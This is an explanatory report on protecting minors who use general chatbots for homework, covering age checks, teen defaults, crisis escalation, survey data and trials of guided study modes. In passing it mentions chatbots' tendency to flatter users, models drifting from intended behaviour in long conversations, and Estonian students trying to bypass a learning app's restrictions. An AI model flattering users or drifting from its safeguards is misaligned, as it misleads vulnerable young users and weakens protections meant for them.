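# Protecting minors who use general chatbots for homework: age checks, content defaults and escalation

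## What changes when the homework tool is a general chatbot?

A general chatbot answers questions on any subject. The best known are ChatGPT from OpenAI, Gemini from Google, Copilot from Microsoft and Claude from Anthropic. Teenagers use them widely, and schoolwork is one of the main reasons. Students can get this help without involving a school, usually by opening a personal account with the company. Sometimes they don't need an account. For example, Google lets visitors use some features of Gemini's website without signing in.

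A learning program that a school chooses works within narrower limits than a general chatbot. A student who types into an algebra program about a quarrel with a friend gets nothing useful back. The school also knows who its students are. When it brings in a general assistant, it provides and administers the students' accounts under a contract with the company. Before students of 13 and over can use Microsoft's classroom chatbot, administrators have to tag each student's account with an age group, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft opens Copilot Chat to students aged 13 and up*. The account therefore comes with the student's age group, and age is the hardest fact for a company to establish about a stranger.

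At the other end are companion chatbots, which are designed to act as a friend or partner, or are capable of doing so. Some laws define the term broadly enough to include general assistants, and companies also blur the distinction in how they describe their products. Microsoft calls Copilot "your personal AI companion" in its terms of use, but its guide for young people describes AI as "a tool, not a friend". Google warns parents that Gemini can feel like a human and that children should not use it to discuss personal problems or secrets. When a signed-in minor uses Gemini, filters are meant to stop it from claiming to be a person or to have emotions, but the minor can still type in a personal problem.

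The main difference is that a general chatbot handles algebra, gossip and distress in one text box, with one model and often one memory. A student can move from one subject to the next without opening a different app or deciding to ask for help. If the chatbot has persistent memory, meaning it uses earlier conversations in later ones, something a student mentioned during a history essay can shape an answer weeks later.

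Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested Claude with accounts representing users of 13 to 17. When testers signalled a crisis, Claude did well: it offered helplines and stayed on the crisis when they tried to change the subject. But Common Sense Media concluded that, across the wider range of sensitive topics, an assistant with many uses cannot reliably judge when to inform, listen or refer someone elsewhere. The tests covered only Claude, which does not admit minors, but the reason given for the failure, that the assistant has many uses, would apply to any general assistant.

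### Where a safeguard can sit

A company can put protections in five places, and they differ in what information reaches them.

The deepest is the model's training. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for appropriate answers, to shape how Claude responds to talk of suicide and self-harm. The standard for an appropriate answer comes partly from people's feedback and partly from the company's own idea of how Claude should behave. Training affects the model's answers wherever it is used, including signed-out sessions. But because training happens before any particular user arrives, the model's only information about her is what she types and whatever the company adds.

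A company can adapt a general chatbot for teenagers through the system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the model. Users do not normally see these instructions, though Anthropic publishes the ones for its own app. Unlike training, a system prompt can tell the model that a particular user is 15 and how to act on that. This works only as well as the company's information about the user's age, and it is not enough on its own. Anthropic may supply a child-safety prompt to organisations that build products for minors on its models, but it tells them that such measures can fail and that they should add their own, such as age checks, filters and monitoring.

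Filters are separate programs that check the text going into the model or coming out of it. Microsoft runs every message to Copilot through its safeguards before Copilot replies. Anthropic uses a classifier, a small AI model that scans live conversations for signs of suicidal thinking. Because a filter is separate, it can still work when a long conversation has led the main model away from its intended behavior. But it checks only text, and a short story about self-harm can look much like a confession, so Anthropic's classifier flags fiction as well.

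The interface around the conversation can also include safeguards. When Anthropic's classifier detects a risk, a banner appears with helplines for the user's country. OpenAI has built in break reminders and a caution against uploading sensitive images. These elements need a trigger, such as a filter or a clock, but they show everyone the same vetted wording, which isn't guaranteed when a model writes each reply afresh.

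Account settings hold the user's age or estimated age, the hours of use, the features available and any link to a parent. A parent with a linked ChatGPT account can change selected settings and receive some alerts, but OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that parents cannot see the conversations. Parents can also block Copilot or limit its hours from outside the chatbot, using Microsoft's family tools or the settings on an Apple or Google device.

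Any protection meant specifically for distressed teenagers is difficult to provide because it has to combine age information from the account with signs of distress in the conversation.

### The three levers

Companies have three main ways of treating minors differently. Age assurance is any method of establishing a user's age or age band, from a typed birth date to an identity document. Defaults are the settings and behaviour that apply unless someone changes them. Escalation is any step beyond an ordinary reply when a user seems at risk, from showing a helpline to alerting a parent or the police.

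OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a product that combines age checks, content defaults and escalation. OpenAI moves users into it automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17, or if its age prediction system estimates from their account's behaviour and details that they are under 18. The product sets tighter limits on content such as graphic violence and romantic roleplay. When a student seems to be taking a shortcut on homework, a reminder can steer her towards Study Mode, in which the chatbot guides her through a problem with questions and hints instead of giving the answer. Teenagers or parents can also choose Study Hours, when Study Mode is on by default, and parents can set Quiet Hours. OpenAI notifies linked parents in what it calls limited high-risk situations, and it is extending these notifications to eating disorders.

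### Thirteen, sixteen, eighteen

Three ages recur in the rules, and they came from different places.

The age threshold of 13 comes from a US privacy law. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, passed in 1998, requires commercial services to get a parent's verifiable consent before they collect personal information from a child under 13. It applies to services aimed at these children and to general services that know a particular user is under 13. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the act, explain that Congress thought younger children were especially vulnerable to marketers and less able to understand the risks of sharing data. The act does not govern what children may see. It also does not require a general service to ask users' ages, and a service that does ask, in a neutral way, may rely on a false answer. A company can therefore largely avoid the consent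 rules by setting a minimum age of 13 and asking users one question about their age.

Sixteen also matters mostly because of data laws. From January 2027, California will require operating systems to send apps a signal giving the age band of the device's main user. The amended statute, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, sets four bands: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and 18 or over. Legislators took them from the state's consumer privacy act, according to the California Assembly's *AB 1043* (2025). The statute calls anyone under 18 a "child", a word that in most discussion of chatbots means someone under 13. The adult who sets up the device enters the age, so the signal's accuracy depends on that adult. Google requires people to be 16 to manage their own account in Bulgaria and Croatia, 15 in Vietnam and the Czech Republic, and 14 in South Korea and Austria.

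Protections for minors usually stop at 18. At that age, OpenAI turns off its teen safeguards by default and ends the link to a parent, according to *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*.

The providers' own minimum ages in late 2026 are similar. They are stated in OpenAI's *Is ChatGPT safe for all ages?*, the Google and Microsoft help pages, and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025).

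| Service | Minimum age, personal account | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 13 | Parental consent required up to 18 |
| Gemini | 13, or the country's own threshold | Under-13s may use it if a parent turns it on, except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK |
| Copilot | 13, higher in some countries | Parents can block it or limit hours and features |
| Claude | 18, or the local age of consent to the service if higher | Other organisations' products built on Claude may admit minors, with added safeguards |

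Anthropic says it sets a higher age limit because younger users face a heightened risk of harm. It asks people to affirm that they are at least 18 when they sign up, reviews accounts whose users mention being younger, and closes those it confirms belong to minors. In some US states it also receives age information from the app store. Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* tells people who cannot get into the mobile app that Apple or Google has identified them as under 18, and that any correction must come from that company.

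### Two ways to get an age wrong

An age check can miss a minor by treating someone under 18 as an adult, or it can wrongly flag an adult as a minor. How many of each error a service makes depends on the check's accuracy and on the base rate, which is the share of minors among everyone checked.

Suppose a service has a million accounts and minors hold 100,000 of them, a base rate of 10%. Its age check is right for 90% of minors and 90% of adults. It identifies 90,000 minors and misses 10,000, but it also flags 90,000 adults, so half the people it places in the teenage version are adults. If minors hold only 20,000 of the accounts, the same check identifies 18,000 of them and wrongly flags 98,000 adults. That is more than five adults for every minor, because minors are a smaller share of the accounts.

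Raising the cut-off in an age check keeps out more minors but also rejects more adults. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Age Assurance Online* (2026) gives the example of software that estimates age from a face. It cannot reliably tell someone just over the threshold from someone just under it, so a service that wants to keep minors out has to reject everybody who is not clearly older, including many 19-year-olds.

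An adult wrongly placed in the teenage version of ChatGPT is also likelier to want the error fixed than a teenager wrongly placed in the adult version. The adult gets an email and a prompt, and can prove her age to Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie or, depending on the country, an identity document. This takes some effort and means giving up some privacy. A teenager whom OpenAI has moved to an adult account too early can go through the same procedure to get the protections back, but she may well prefer not to. Her parents cannot do it for her, and OpenAI advises them to talk to her about it. Minors mistaken for adults are therefore likely to stay on adult accounts unless OpenAI's own estimate of their age changes.

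### One evening, three levers

In a hypothetical case, a 15-year-old with a personal account on a general chatbot uploads a chemistry worksheet at 10 p.m. on a school night and asks for help balancing the equations. Forty minutes later, in the same conversation, she writes that she sees no point in going to school.

Age assurance has succeeded or failed before the student uploads anything. If she gave her real birth date, the company treats her as a teenager. If she said she was 19, the company has to infer her real age from how she uses the account. OpenAI's age prediction uses general topics, the age of the account and the times of day when someone is usually active, according to *Our approach to age prediction*. A chemistry worksheet at ten at night fits a 15-year-old and a first-year university student equally well, so one evening's use will seldom show which she is.

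When a student asks a chatbot for help balancing chemical equations at ten at night, the default settings matter most. An account with no teenage settings may give her the balanced equations. With a guided mode switched on, the chatbot asks her how many oxygen atoms are on each side. If her parents have set quiet hours from ten, she can't use the chatbot and has to finish the worksheet another way. She also can't confide in it later that night, and whether that is better for her depends on whom she would tell instead.

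At 10:40 the issue becomes escalation, and the student's message is hard to interpret. It doesn't mention self-harm, and a student who is tired, being bullied by classmates or thinking of suicide could have typed it. The model's training and system prompt largely determine whether it asks what she means or returns to the equations. A filter that reacts only to explicit danger will probably miss the message. A filter broad enough to catch it will also flag many students complaining about Monday, because serious risk is rare among such remarks.

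If the assistant does react, the mildest steps do not depend on knowing her age. It can ask a follow-up question or show a helpline, as Anthropic does for its users, who have all affirmed that they are adults. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* describes the company's 2025 plan to notify a parent when its system detects acute distress, and perhaps to involve the police if, in a rare emergency, it cannot reach one. But a parent would be notified only if the company is treating the student as a minor, she or her parent has linked the accounts, and the system rates her message as serious enough. The plan does not include notifying her chemistry teacher, who set the worksheet.

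By default, Microsoft does not personalise Copilot's answers to young people from their conversation history. This protects their privacy, but it probably also means that if a student says something worrying one evening and something similar in a new conversation the next, Copilot will respond as though it were the first time.

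## What do adolescents use chatbots for?

The 15-year-old in that example uses one chatbot for chemistry and, forty minutes later, for something personal. Surveys measure fairly well how many teenagers use chatbots for schoolwork. They are much weaker on personal use, and almost none measure how many teenagers do both in the same account.

*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found that 64% of US teenagers aged 13 to 17 used chatbots. Of those surveyed, 57% had used them to search for information, 54% to get help with schoolwork and 47% for fun. Only 16% had used them for casual conversation, and 12% for emotional support or advice. Ipsos surveyed 1,458 teenagers and one parent of each for Pew from 25 September to 9 October 2025, drawing the families from a panel recruited by random sampling. The margin of error is 3.3 percentage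 points either way.

### Homework

Most of these students use a chatbot for a limited part of their schoolwork. Ten percent said they did all or most of it with a chatbot's help, 21% said some and 23% a little. Researching a topic was the most common task (48%), followed by solving a maths problem (43%) and editing their own writing (35%).

Heavy use is more common in poorer households. One in five teenagers with a family income under $30,000 did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot, against 15% of those between $30,000 and $75,000 and 7% of those above $75,000. So did 18% of Black teenagers, 16% of Hispanic teenagers and 6% of White teenagers. Pew reports income and ethnicity separately, so it is unclear how much of the ethnic difference is due to income. The ethnic gap is proportionally smaller among teenagers who had ever used a chatbot for schoolwork, at 60% of Black, 62% of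 Hispanic and 49% of White teenagers. A default that withholds finished answers would therefore change homework most for students from poorer families, who may also have fewer other people to ask.

Pew found that 13% of teenagers in 2023 and 26% in 2024 had used ChatGPT for schoolwork, compared with 54% who had used any chatbot for it in 2025. The earlier questions covered only ChatGPT, so they missed students who did their schoolwork with other chatbots, such as Gemini. This change of wording probably explains only a small part of the apparent doubling each year. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) quotes Pew figures from autumn 2025 showing that 59% of teenagers used ChatGPT, so only about 5% used some other chatbot and never ChatGPT. An exact ChatGPT-only figure for schoolwork in 2025 can't be calculated, because some teenagers who use ChatGPT may do their homework in Gemini, which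 23% used.

Use seems to have grown since. For Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), the polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,204 minors aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. It found that 86% use AI, but this figure counts the AI summaries at the top of search results, so it is not comparable with Pew's. The survey's question about chatbots is closer to Pew's, and 71% of those aged 13 to 15 and 77% of those aged 16 and 17 had used one. Among the minors who used AI, 85% used it for schoolwork and 21% did so every day. Those who found it hard to stay focused on assignments were more likely than others to use it for schoolwork at least weekly (56% against 45%).

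Common Sense Media also found that 58% of children aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that another survey by the same organisation, in October, put the figure at nearly half. Even the lower figure means that many children start before 13, the minimum age for most services, though some may be using Gemini with a parent's permission.

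In the March survey, 78% of minors who used AI did so on their own phone, computer or tablet, and 44% on a school device. Students on a school device aren't necessarily using a school account, because they can open a personal ChatGPT account on a school laptop.

British figures look much the same. In a 2025 survey of 1,000 minors aged 9 to 17, which *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* credits to Bunting and Huggins, 64% had used chatbots, most commonly for schoolwork and information. ChatGPT was again the most used (43%), ahead of Gemini (32%) and Snapchat's My AI (31%).

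Students have mixed views on how AI affects their learning. In Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking*, 66% of teenage users said AI helped them understand schoolwork and not just finish it faster, while 39% felt they were missing out on learning.

### Personal matters

Estimates of how many young people talk to AI about personal problems range from 12% to nearly 60%. Much of that spread probably comes from differences in question wording, and some of the rest from differences in who was surveyed.

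McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. Of these, 19.2% had used a chatbot for mental health advice, up from 13.1% a year earlier according to *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), published by RAND, the research organisation where McBain works. The share among minors must be lower than 19.2%, since the odds of such use were 3.65 times as high at 18 to 21 as at 12 to 14, after adjustment for sex, ethnicity and other characteristics. More than 90% of those who had sought advice called it somewhat or very helpful, though the researchers warn that this may reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter.

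The Jed Foundation (2026), a youth suicide prevention charity, surveyed more than 5,500 middle and high school students between October 2025 and April 2026. The students attended 21 schools and districts already enrolled in the foundation's programmes, so they are not a national sample.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted as personal use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | Ages 13 to 17 | Getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot | 12% |
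| McBain and colleagues | Ages 12 to 21 | Advice or help from a chatbot when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19% |
| Common Sense Media | Ages 9 to 17 | Discussing feelings or personal problems with AI | 37% of AI users, about 32% of everyone |
| The Jed Foundation | Middle and high school students | Using AI when sad, stressed or lonely | Nearly 60% |

The last row has the loosest wording. A student who revises with ChatGPT because she is scared of tomorrow's test could truthfully say she has used AI while stressed, even if she has never confided in it. Some real conversations are also hard to classify. A 15-year-old in Texas told NPR that he used chatbots to write himself practice questions. Before a chemistry test, he also kept asking ChatGPT, "Will I be OK? Will my GPA still be fine?" One survey could count that as schoolwork and another as emotional support.

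According to Pew, 64% of teenagers had used chatbots, 54% had used them for schoolwork and 12% for emotional support. Between about 2% and 12% of teenagers had therefore used them for both purposes. At least three-quarters of those who used chatbots for schoolwork had, by their own account, never sought emotional support from one.

NPR's account of the completed Jed Foundation study gives a very different picture, with nearly two-thirds of students using chatbots both for schoolwork and either as companions or when distressed. Two days earlier, *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support* (Chatterjee, 2026) gave a figure of four in five for teenagers. The foundation's July preview reported that four in five students used any AI, while NPR later reported 90% for chatbots alone. These numbers are hard to reconcile, and Pew's random sample is the safer guide to how many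 teenagers deliberately look for support. But Pew's figures are more than a year old, and RAND's two surveys suggest that the share is rising.

Nearly all minors would still talk to a person first about their feelings. When Common Sense Media asked minors whom they would turn to first, 5% chose a chatbot. The share was 16% among those who rated their happiness at six out of ten or lower and 2% among the happiest.

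Adolescents can have personal conversations in a general assistant or in a companion app, and surveys don't always separate the two. In a survey of more than 1,300 people aged 13 to 24 by Surgo Health and the Jed Foundation, reported in the foundation's *AI Can Be a Bridge to Care*, 69% of those who had used generative AI for their mental health had used tools not designed for that purpose. That category includes ChatGPT and most companion chatbots. Pew's question also grouped them, giving ChatGPT, Copilot and the companion service Character.ai as examples of chatbots. A teenager who does homework in one chatbot and confides in another would therefore give the same answers as one who does both in ChatGPT.

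### What parents know

In Pew's survey, 51% of parents said their teenager used chatbots, while 64% of teenagers said they did. Most of the gap comes from the 28% of parents who were unsure, rather than from parents who wrongly said no. Only 18% of parents said their teenager did not use chatbots, although about 36% of teenagers did not.

Parents also view schoolwork help and emotional support very differently, though teenagers can get both from the same chatbot. In the Pew survey, 58% of parents were comfortable with a chatbot helping with schoolwork, while 18% were comfortable with it giving emotional support and 58% were opposed. Some 54% had ever talked to their teenager about chatbots. Among parents with incomes under $30,000, whose teenagers were the most likely to do most of their schoolwork with chatbots, the share was 43%.

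Teenagers seldom volunteer information about their chatbot use. McBain and colleagues found that 63% of young people who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot had told nobody. In Common Sense Media's March survey, 17% of minors who used chatbots had seen something they felt was not all right or not meant for their age, and a third of those had told a trusted adult. *What Parents Can See* (2026) found a similar divide on Reddit, where teenagers in their own forums most often discussed emotional support and personal advice, which parents mentioned less in theirs. Parents who post about a child's chatbot are hardly typical, so the comparison is better evidence of what parents notice than of how many know about their children's use.

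### When one app does both

Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues (2026), in *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, looked at what young people typed instead of asking them about it. Their data came from 3,363 American minors whose parents had installed Aura, a paid monitoring service with an optional keyboard that records keystrokes. Some of the researchers work for Aura. They grouped everything a user typed into one AI app in one day into an "app-day", and collected 42,355 app-days between January and September 2025. A language model labelled each app-day with one or more themes, and the team checked its labels against a hand-coded sample.

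The minors used the chatbot as a tool on 62% of app-days, a category that includes homework, general questions and requests for pictures. They chatted with it as if with a friend on 6% of app-days and sought support for feelings such as sadness or anxiety on 3%. But at least once, 25% of users had chatted as if with a friend and 12% had sought that kind of support. Most surveys ask whether someone has ever used a chatbot in a given way, which makes occasional uses look as prominent as regular ones.

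When minors used an app for friendship, emotional support or practising a difficult conversation, they often also used it as a tool the same day. Tool use often appeared alone, though, because it was much more common. There were 26,343 app-days with tool use and 1,292 with support for sadness or anxiety, so at most 5% of tool-use days could have included that support. For friend-like chat, the maximum is 10%. A homework session is therefore a weak sign that a student will bring up something personal.

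More than 250 of the minors had sought support from ChatGPT, a general assistant, for sadness or anxiety, and more than 450 had treated it as a friend. Sexual role-play appeared on 15% of app-days and was more common in companion apps and among younger users.

These findings have several limitations. The keyboard recorded typing in mobile apps but not in browsers, so it missed any homework that students did on a chatbot's website. Families who pay for monitoring are not representative of all families. Minors could switch the keyboard off, and the researchers expect that some did so for the conversations they most wanted to hide. An app-day can also include several unrelated conversations, or conversations from two people who share a tablet.

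Other collections of real conversations give even less evidence of what adolescents use chatbots for. *Thematic and Task-Based Categorization of K-12 GenAI Usages with Hierarchical Topic Modeling* (2025) uses ChatGPT logs from a school pilot across a small German-speaking country, from August 2024 to June 2025. The researchers had no access to students' private accounts. Their anonymised records identified each conversation but not its author, so they could not tell whether a student who asked about fractions later asked about a family quarrel. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, where personal conversations make up 55% to 64% of the total, more than work and coursework combined. Those figures are for users in general, not teenagers.

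### Does homework lead to the rest?

Survey answers would be the same whether a student started with algebra, found the chatbot patient and began to confide in it, or uses her phone for everything, including homework and worries.

Some correlations seem to support the first explanation. In a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, students who reported more school uses of AI were more likely to know someone who considered AI a friend or a romantic partner, according to WBHM's *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship*. But that finding is about people the students know, and schools that use AI heavily may have more students who use it for everything. Common Sense Media's data suggest another explanation. Minors who struggle with schoolwork use AI for it more often, and lonely minors are more likely to discuss their feelings with it (45%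 against 31%). A bad year at school could lead a student to use AI for both schoolwork and emotional support, without either use causing the other.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review of the research, describes the evidence as mostly case reports, self-reports and one-time surveys, which cannot establish the order of events. This also limits claims that chatbots cause distress. Dated logs could show the order. Maheux and colleagues had dates for every app-day, but their published analysis of overlap covers only same-day use. Order alone would not settle the matter, because tool use is so much more common that it would come first for many students by chance.

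The choice of defaults depends partly on whether using chatbots for homework leads students to confide in them. If it does, limiting a chatbot to schoolwork might prevent some of those conversations. If students would confide in chatbots anyway, the same limit would send a worried student to another app, possibly a companion chatbot with weaker protections. An experiment could test this by giving some students a homework-only assistant and others a general one, then tracking what both groups did elsewhere on their phones.

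## Does doing homework with a chatbot help or harm learning?

Using a chatbot for homework can change how much a student learns. Researchers study this by having some students practise with a chatbot and others without one, then giving everyone the same test with no AI. Practice marks aren't enough to measure learning, because a chatbot that can solve the problems will raise almost anyone's marks.

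### The Turkish experiment

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment of this type, which involved nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. According to Tech & Learning, the students were in grades 9 to 11 during the 2023–24 school year and had four 90-minute maths sessions over a semester. In each session they reviewed course material, worked through practice problems and then sat a test without AI.

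The researchers randomly divided the students into three groups for the practice stage. The first had only the course notes and textbook. The second also had GPT Base, a chat window running GPT-4 much as ChatGPT did at the time. The third had GPT Tutor, which ran the same model with instructions to give hints and withhold the answer. Mashable's *AI at School* adds that the team gave GPT Tutor 59 questions, along with prompts from a hired teacher, who showed how she would help students past common mistakes.

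During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On the test, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the group that had practiced without AI. The GPT Tutor group did about as well as the group without AI but, as KQED points out, no better. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought the students without AI were learning the least.

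Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used GPT Base as a "crutch". GPT Tutor's safeguards prevented most of the harm, but although its users did far better in practice, the test showed no extra learning. The experiment covered one subject, in class, and its model made mistakes in school maths that current models rarely make, so some of the harm may have come from wrong answers rather than easy access to answers. GPT Tutor also had a teacher's notes on the problems, which a general assistant lacks when a student photographs a worksheet at home.

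### Later trials

Researchers have published many papers on AI in education since then, but few can show cause and effect. Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University reviewed the field in November 2026. Of the 1,686 papers in their collection, 52 met their standard for strong causal evidence, and 42 of those tested tools for students. Most of the trials added since their March edition took place in universities, and only five tested student tools in American schools. They judged AI more likely to help when students use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work, though neither use helped consistently.

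Kreijkes and colleagues had 344 students in England, aged 14 and 15, study two texts by using a chatbot, taking notes, or doing both. Those who took notes, with or without the chatbot, understood and remembered more than those who used only the chatbot. The students still preferred the chatbot and thought it had helped them more. That is a reason to give less weight to surveys, such as Common Sense Media's, in which teenagers say AI helps them understand schoolwork.

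Oreopoulos and colleagues ran a much larger trial, with 6,997 American students in grades 6 to 8 who practised maths on a computer platform. Some also had an AI tutor that offered hints and explanations. The tutor slowed these students down, so they finished fewer questions, and they did no better overall on a later test than those without it. It helped with one practised item, but only among students who had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on.

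Rismanchian and colleagues looked for the effects of ordinary chatbot use outside experiments. They analysed 3.2 million interactions, from before and after ChatGPT's release, with ALEKS, an online maths program that Americans use from grade 5 to college. Text problems are easier to paste into a chatbot than problems built around a graph. After the release, older students working unsupervised spent less time on the text problems than on the graph problems. When they were later tested under supervision, their odds of getting the text problems right fell by about 25% relative to the graph problems.

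The researchers could not see which students had used a chatbot. But a general decline in maths, from disrupted schooling for example, should have affected both kinds of problem, whereas the gap opened on the kind that students can easily skip by using a chatbot. Rismanchian told FutureEd, an American education think tank, that the same "cognitive surrender" might be happening in writing and science.

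The best evidence that chatbots can help learning comes from college students using ordinary ChatGPT. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Only some were allowed to use AI. On a test straight afterwards, which everyone took without AI, those students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead.

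Contractor and Reyes point to how the students used the chatbot. In their logs, 61% of those who used AI worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations, while 9% had it do the work and 27% did both. Those who had it do the work handed in better essays that day, but the advantage was gone a week later, when they wrote without help. The students chose how to use it, so differences between the students may explain part of this result.

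The students in the college experiment also had a fixed session that they couldn't leave early, and their pay depended on their performance. Both groups spent about the same time learning. At home, a 15-year-old with a worksheet due tomorrow can stop as soon as every answer is filled in. This difference in conditions probably explains much of the gap between the college result and the ALEKS data, in which students spent less time on the problems they could paste into a chatbot.

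Simple comparisons of students who use chatbots and students who don't cannot show whether chatbots help or harm learning. On PISA, the international school test, students who used chatbots for schoolwork scored about 20 points lower in science than those who did not, according to *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of an OpenAI report. Andreas Schleicher, head of education at the OECD, which runs PISA, cautioned that this gap does not show that chatbots caused the lower scores. Students who find schoolwork hard turn to AI more often, so their low marks may well have come first.

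### How a guided mode works

A guided mode gives the same model different instructions. OpenAI worked with teachers and other specialists to write the system prompt for its Study Mode. *Introducing study mode* says the company used a system prompt because it could revise the instructions quickly, and accepted that the mode would sometimes behave inconsistently or make mistakes. OpenAI planned to train the behaviour into its main models later. Google's version in Gemini is called Guided Learning. According to The Decoder, Claude's learning mode asks follow-up questions and encourages students to reflect. Anthropic, which makes Claude, does not let minors open personal accounts.

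A student who wrongly believes that 3(x − 4) equals 3x − 4 would get x = 9 if she solved 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 on her own.

A chatbot that gives the answer straight away solves 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 by multiplying out the bracket to get 3x − 12 = 2x + 5, subtracting 2x from both sides and adding 12 to get x = 17. The student copies the lines and gets full marks. She might notice the 12 and wonder where it came from, but she can finish without noticing it, and in next week's test she may again write 3x − 4 instead of 3x − 12.

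A chatbot in a guided mode asks what she would do first. When she types 3x − 4 = 2x + 5, it suggests trying x = 5 in both 3(x − 4) and 3x − 4. She gets 3 and 11, so the two expressions can't be equal. The chatbot asks what the 3 outside the bracket multiplies. She changes her line to 3x − 12, gets x = 17, and checks that both sides of the equation come to 39. The chatbot then gives her 5(x − 2) = 3x + 8, where the answer is x = 9, without hints to see whether she repeats the mistake.

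The student's worksheet looks the same whether the chatbot gives her the answer or guides her to it. Guidance took several minutes longer, but it revealed her mistake because she had to write the first line herself. Teachers call the hints "scaffolding" because the helper withdraws them as the student manages more alone. OpenAI's Study Mode also prompts students to reflect on how they are working and checks whether they have understood.

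She could also have learned the same lesson more quickly. If she had solved the equation first, got 9, and then seen a full worked solution beside her own, she could have spotted the error in under a minute.

### Who has tested the guided modes

OpenAI tested its Study Mode with more than 300 college students and described the trial in *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026). The students prepared for neuroscience and microeconomics exams in sessions of about 40 minutes. In microeconomics, students using Study Mode scored roughly 15% higher than a group that studied with Google Search and YouTube. In neuroscience, OpenAI could not detect a difference between the two groups, and it says technical problems cut into some students' study time.

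No group in this trial used ordinary ChatGPT, so the result is evidence that Study Mode can be better than searching the web, at least in one subject, but not that it is better than a chatbot that simply answers. The participants were also older than the teenagers for whom OpenAI now promotes the feature. OpenAI cited "promising gains" from its own early evaluation, probably this trial, when it launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026.

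There is little independent evidence on Study Mode with school-age students. In a trial that Walker and colleagues include, Kao and colleagues gave 90 tenth-graders in Taiwan inquiry tasks with Study Mode, with feedback from classmates, or with neither. The Study Mode group scored highest on argumentation and critical thinking. It did not differ significantly from the others in how well students monitored and managed their own learning, which is the skill they would need at home. This trial also had no group using ordinary ChatGPT. A Tom's Guide reviewer gave Study Mode a wrong algebra answer on purpose, and it walked her through the method, but her test is little evidence of what students learn from the feature.

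Google's largest published result comes from Sierra Leone, where its LearnLM team and partner Fab AI ran a trial of Guided Learning with 1,763 students in 48 maths classrooms (*Teaching with Gemini*, 2026). Half of the classrooms used it in two lessons a week for eight weeks, and the others had their normal lessons. Average scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations more in the classrooms using Guided Learning than in the others, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The margin of error was wide, from almost no effect to nearly twice that.

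Teachers in this trial set the objectives, wrote the opening prompts, put students in pairs and led a discussion afterwards. Students looked mainly for direct answers in only 5% of conversations, and Gemini gave a direct solution in 2.1% of its messages. Those figures seem unlikely to hold for a student working alone at home without a teacher's guidance.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a closely supervised British trial with 165 students. Google's LearnLM model drafted messages on the maths platform Eedi, and human tutors checked each one before it was sent. These students solved 66.2% of problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for students who had human tutors alone. In a commentary on the study, No More Marking notes that the students were in an ordinary class with a teacher present, not at home. *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve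 Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes* (Vanzo, Pal Chowdhury and Sachan, 2025) did test homework, with high-school students learning English, but the researchers wrote the prompts that ran each session.

The pattern is similar at universities. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covered 7,200 students over three semesters. Instructors built AI tools for their own courses, and their students did better in supervised exams. In each of these cases, someone who knew the course had shaped the help. A chatbot on a student's personal account has only the company's general instructions and whatever the student types.

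A randomised trial in Estonia may soon provide better evidence. The University of Tartu, Stanford and OpenAI are testing a student learning app with nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18. OpenAI's November 2026 report on its work with governments did not yet include learning results, but it did include students' ratings of the app: 3.07 out of 5 on average, and −27.5 on a scale from −100 to 100 that measures whether people would recommend it. Only 182 students replied, so the ratings may mostly reflect students with complaints. ARY News reports that some Estonian students try to bypass the restrictions to get direct answers.

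### Guidance against answers

A company choosing a default needs to know how a chatbot that guides students compares with one that gives them answers. Besides the Turkish experiment, Fütterer and colleagues, Blasco and Charisi, and Cao and colleagues tested versions of this comparison, and Walker and colleagues summarise all three studies.

| Trial | Students | Versions compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
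| Bastani and colleagues | Nearly 1,000 in Turkish high schools | Hints and teacher's notes, or plain GPT-4 | Plain GPT-4 lowered test scores by 17%; hints largely avoided this |
| Fütterer and colleagues | 241 in Germany, grades 7 to 9 | ChatGPT with added prompts on study strategies or on why the subject matters, or standard ChatGPT | No significant difference in knowledge |
| Blasco and Charisi | 122 in Belgian and Spanish high schools | Step-by-step reasoning, or the solution alone; questions, or direct help | Reasoning improved performance; questions were more engaging, but students found them less helpful |
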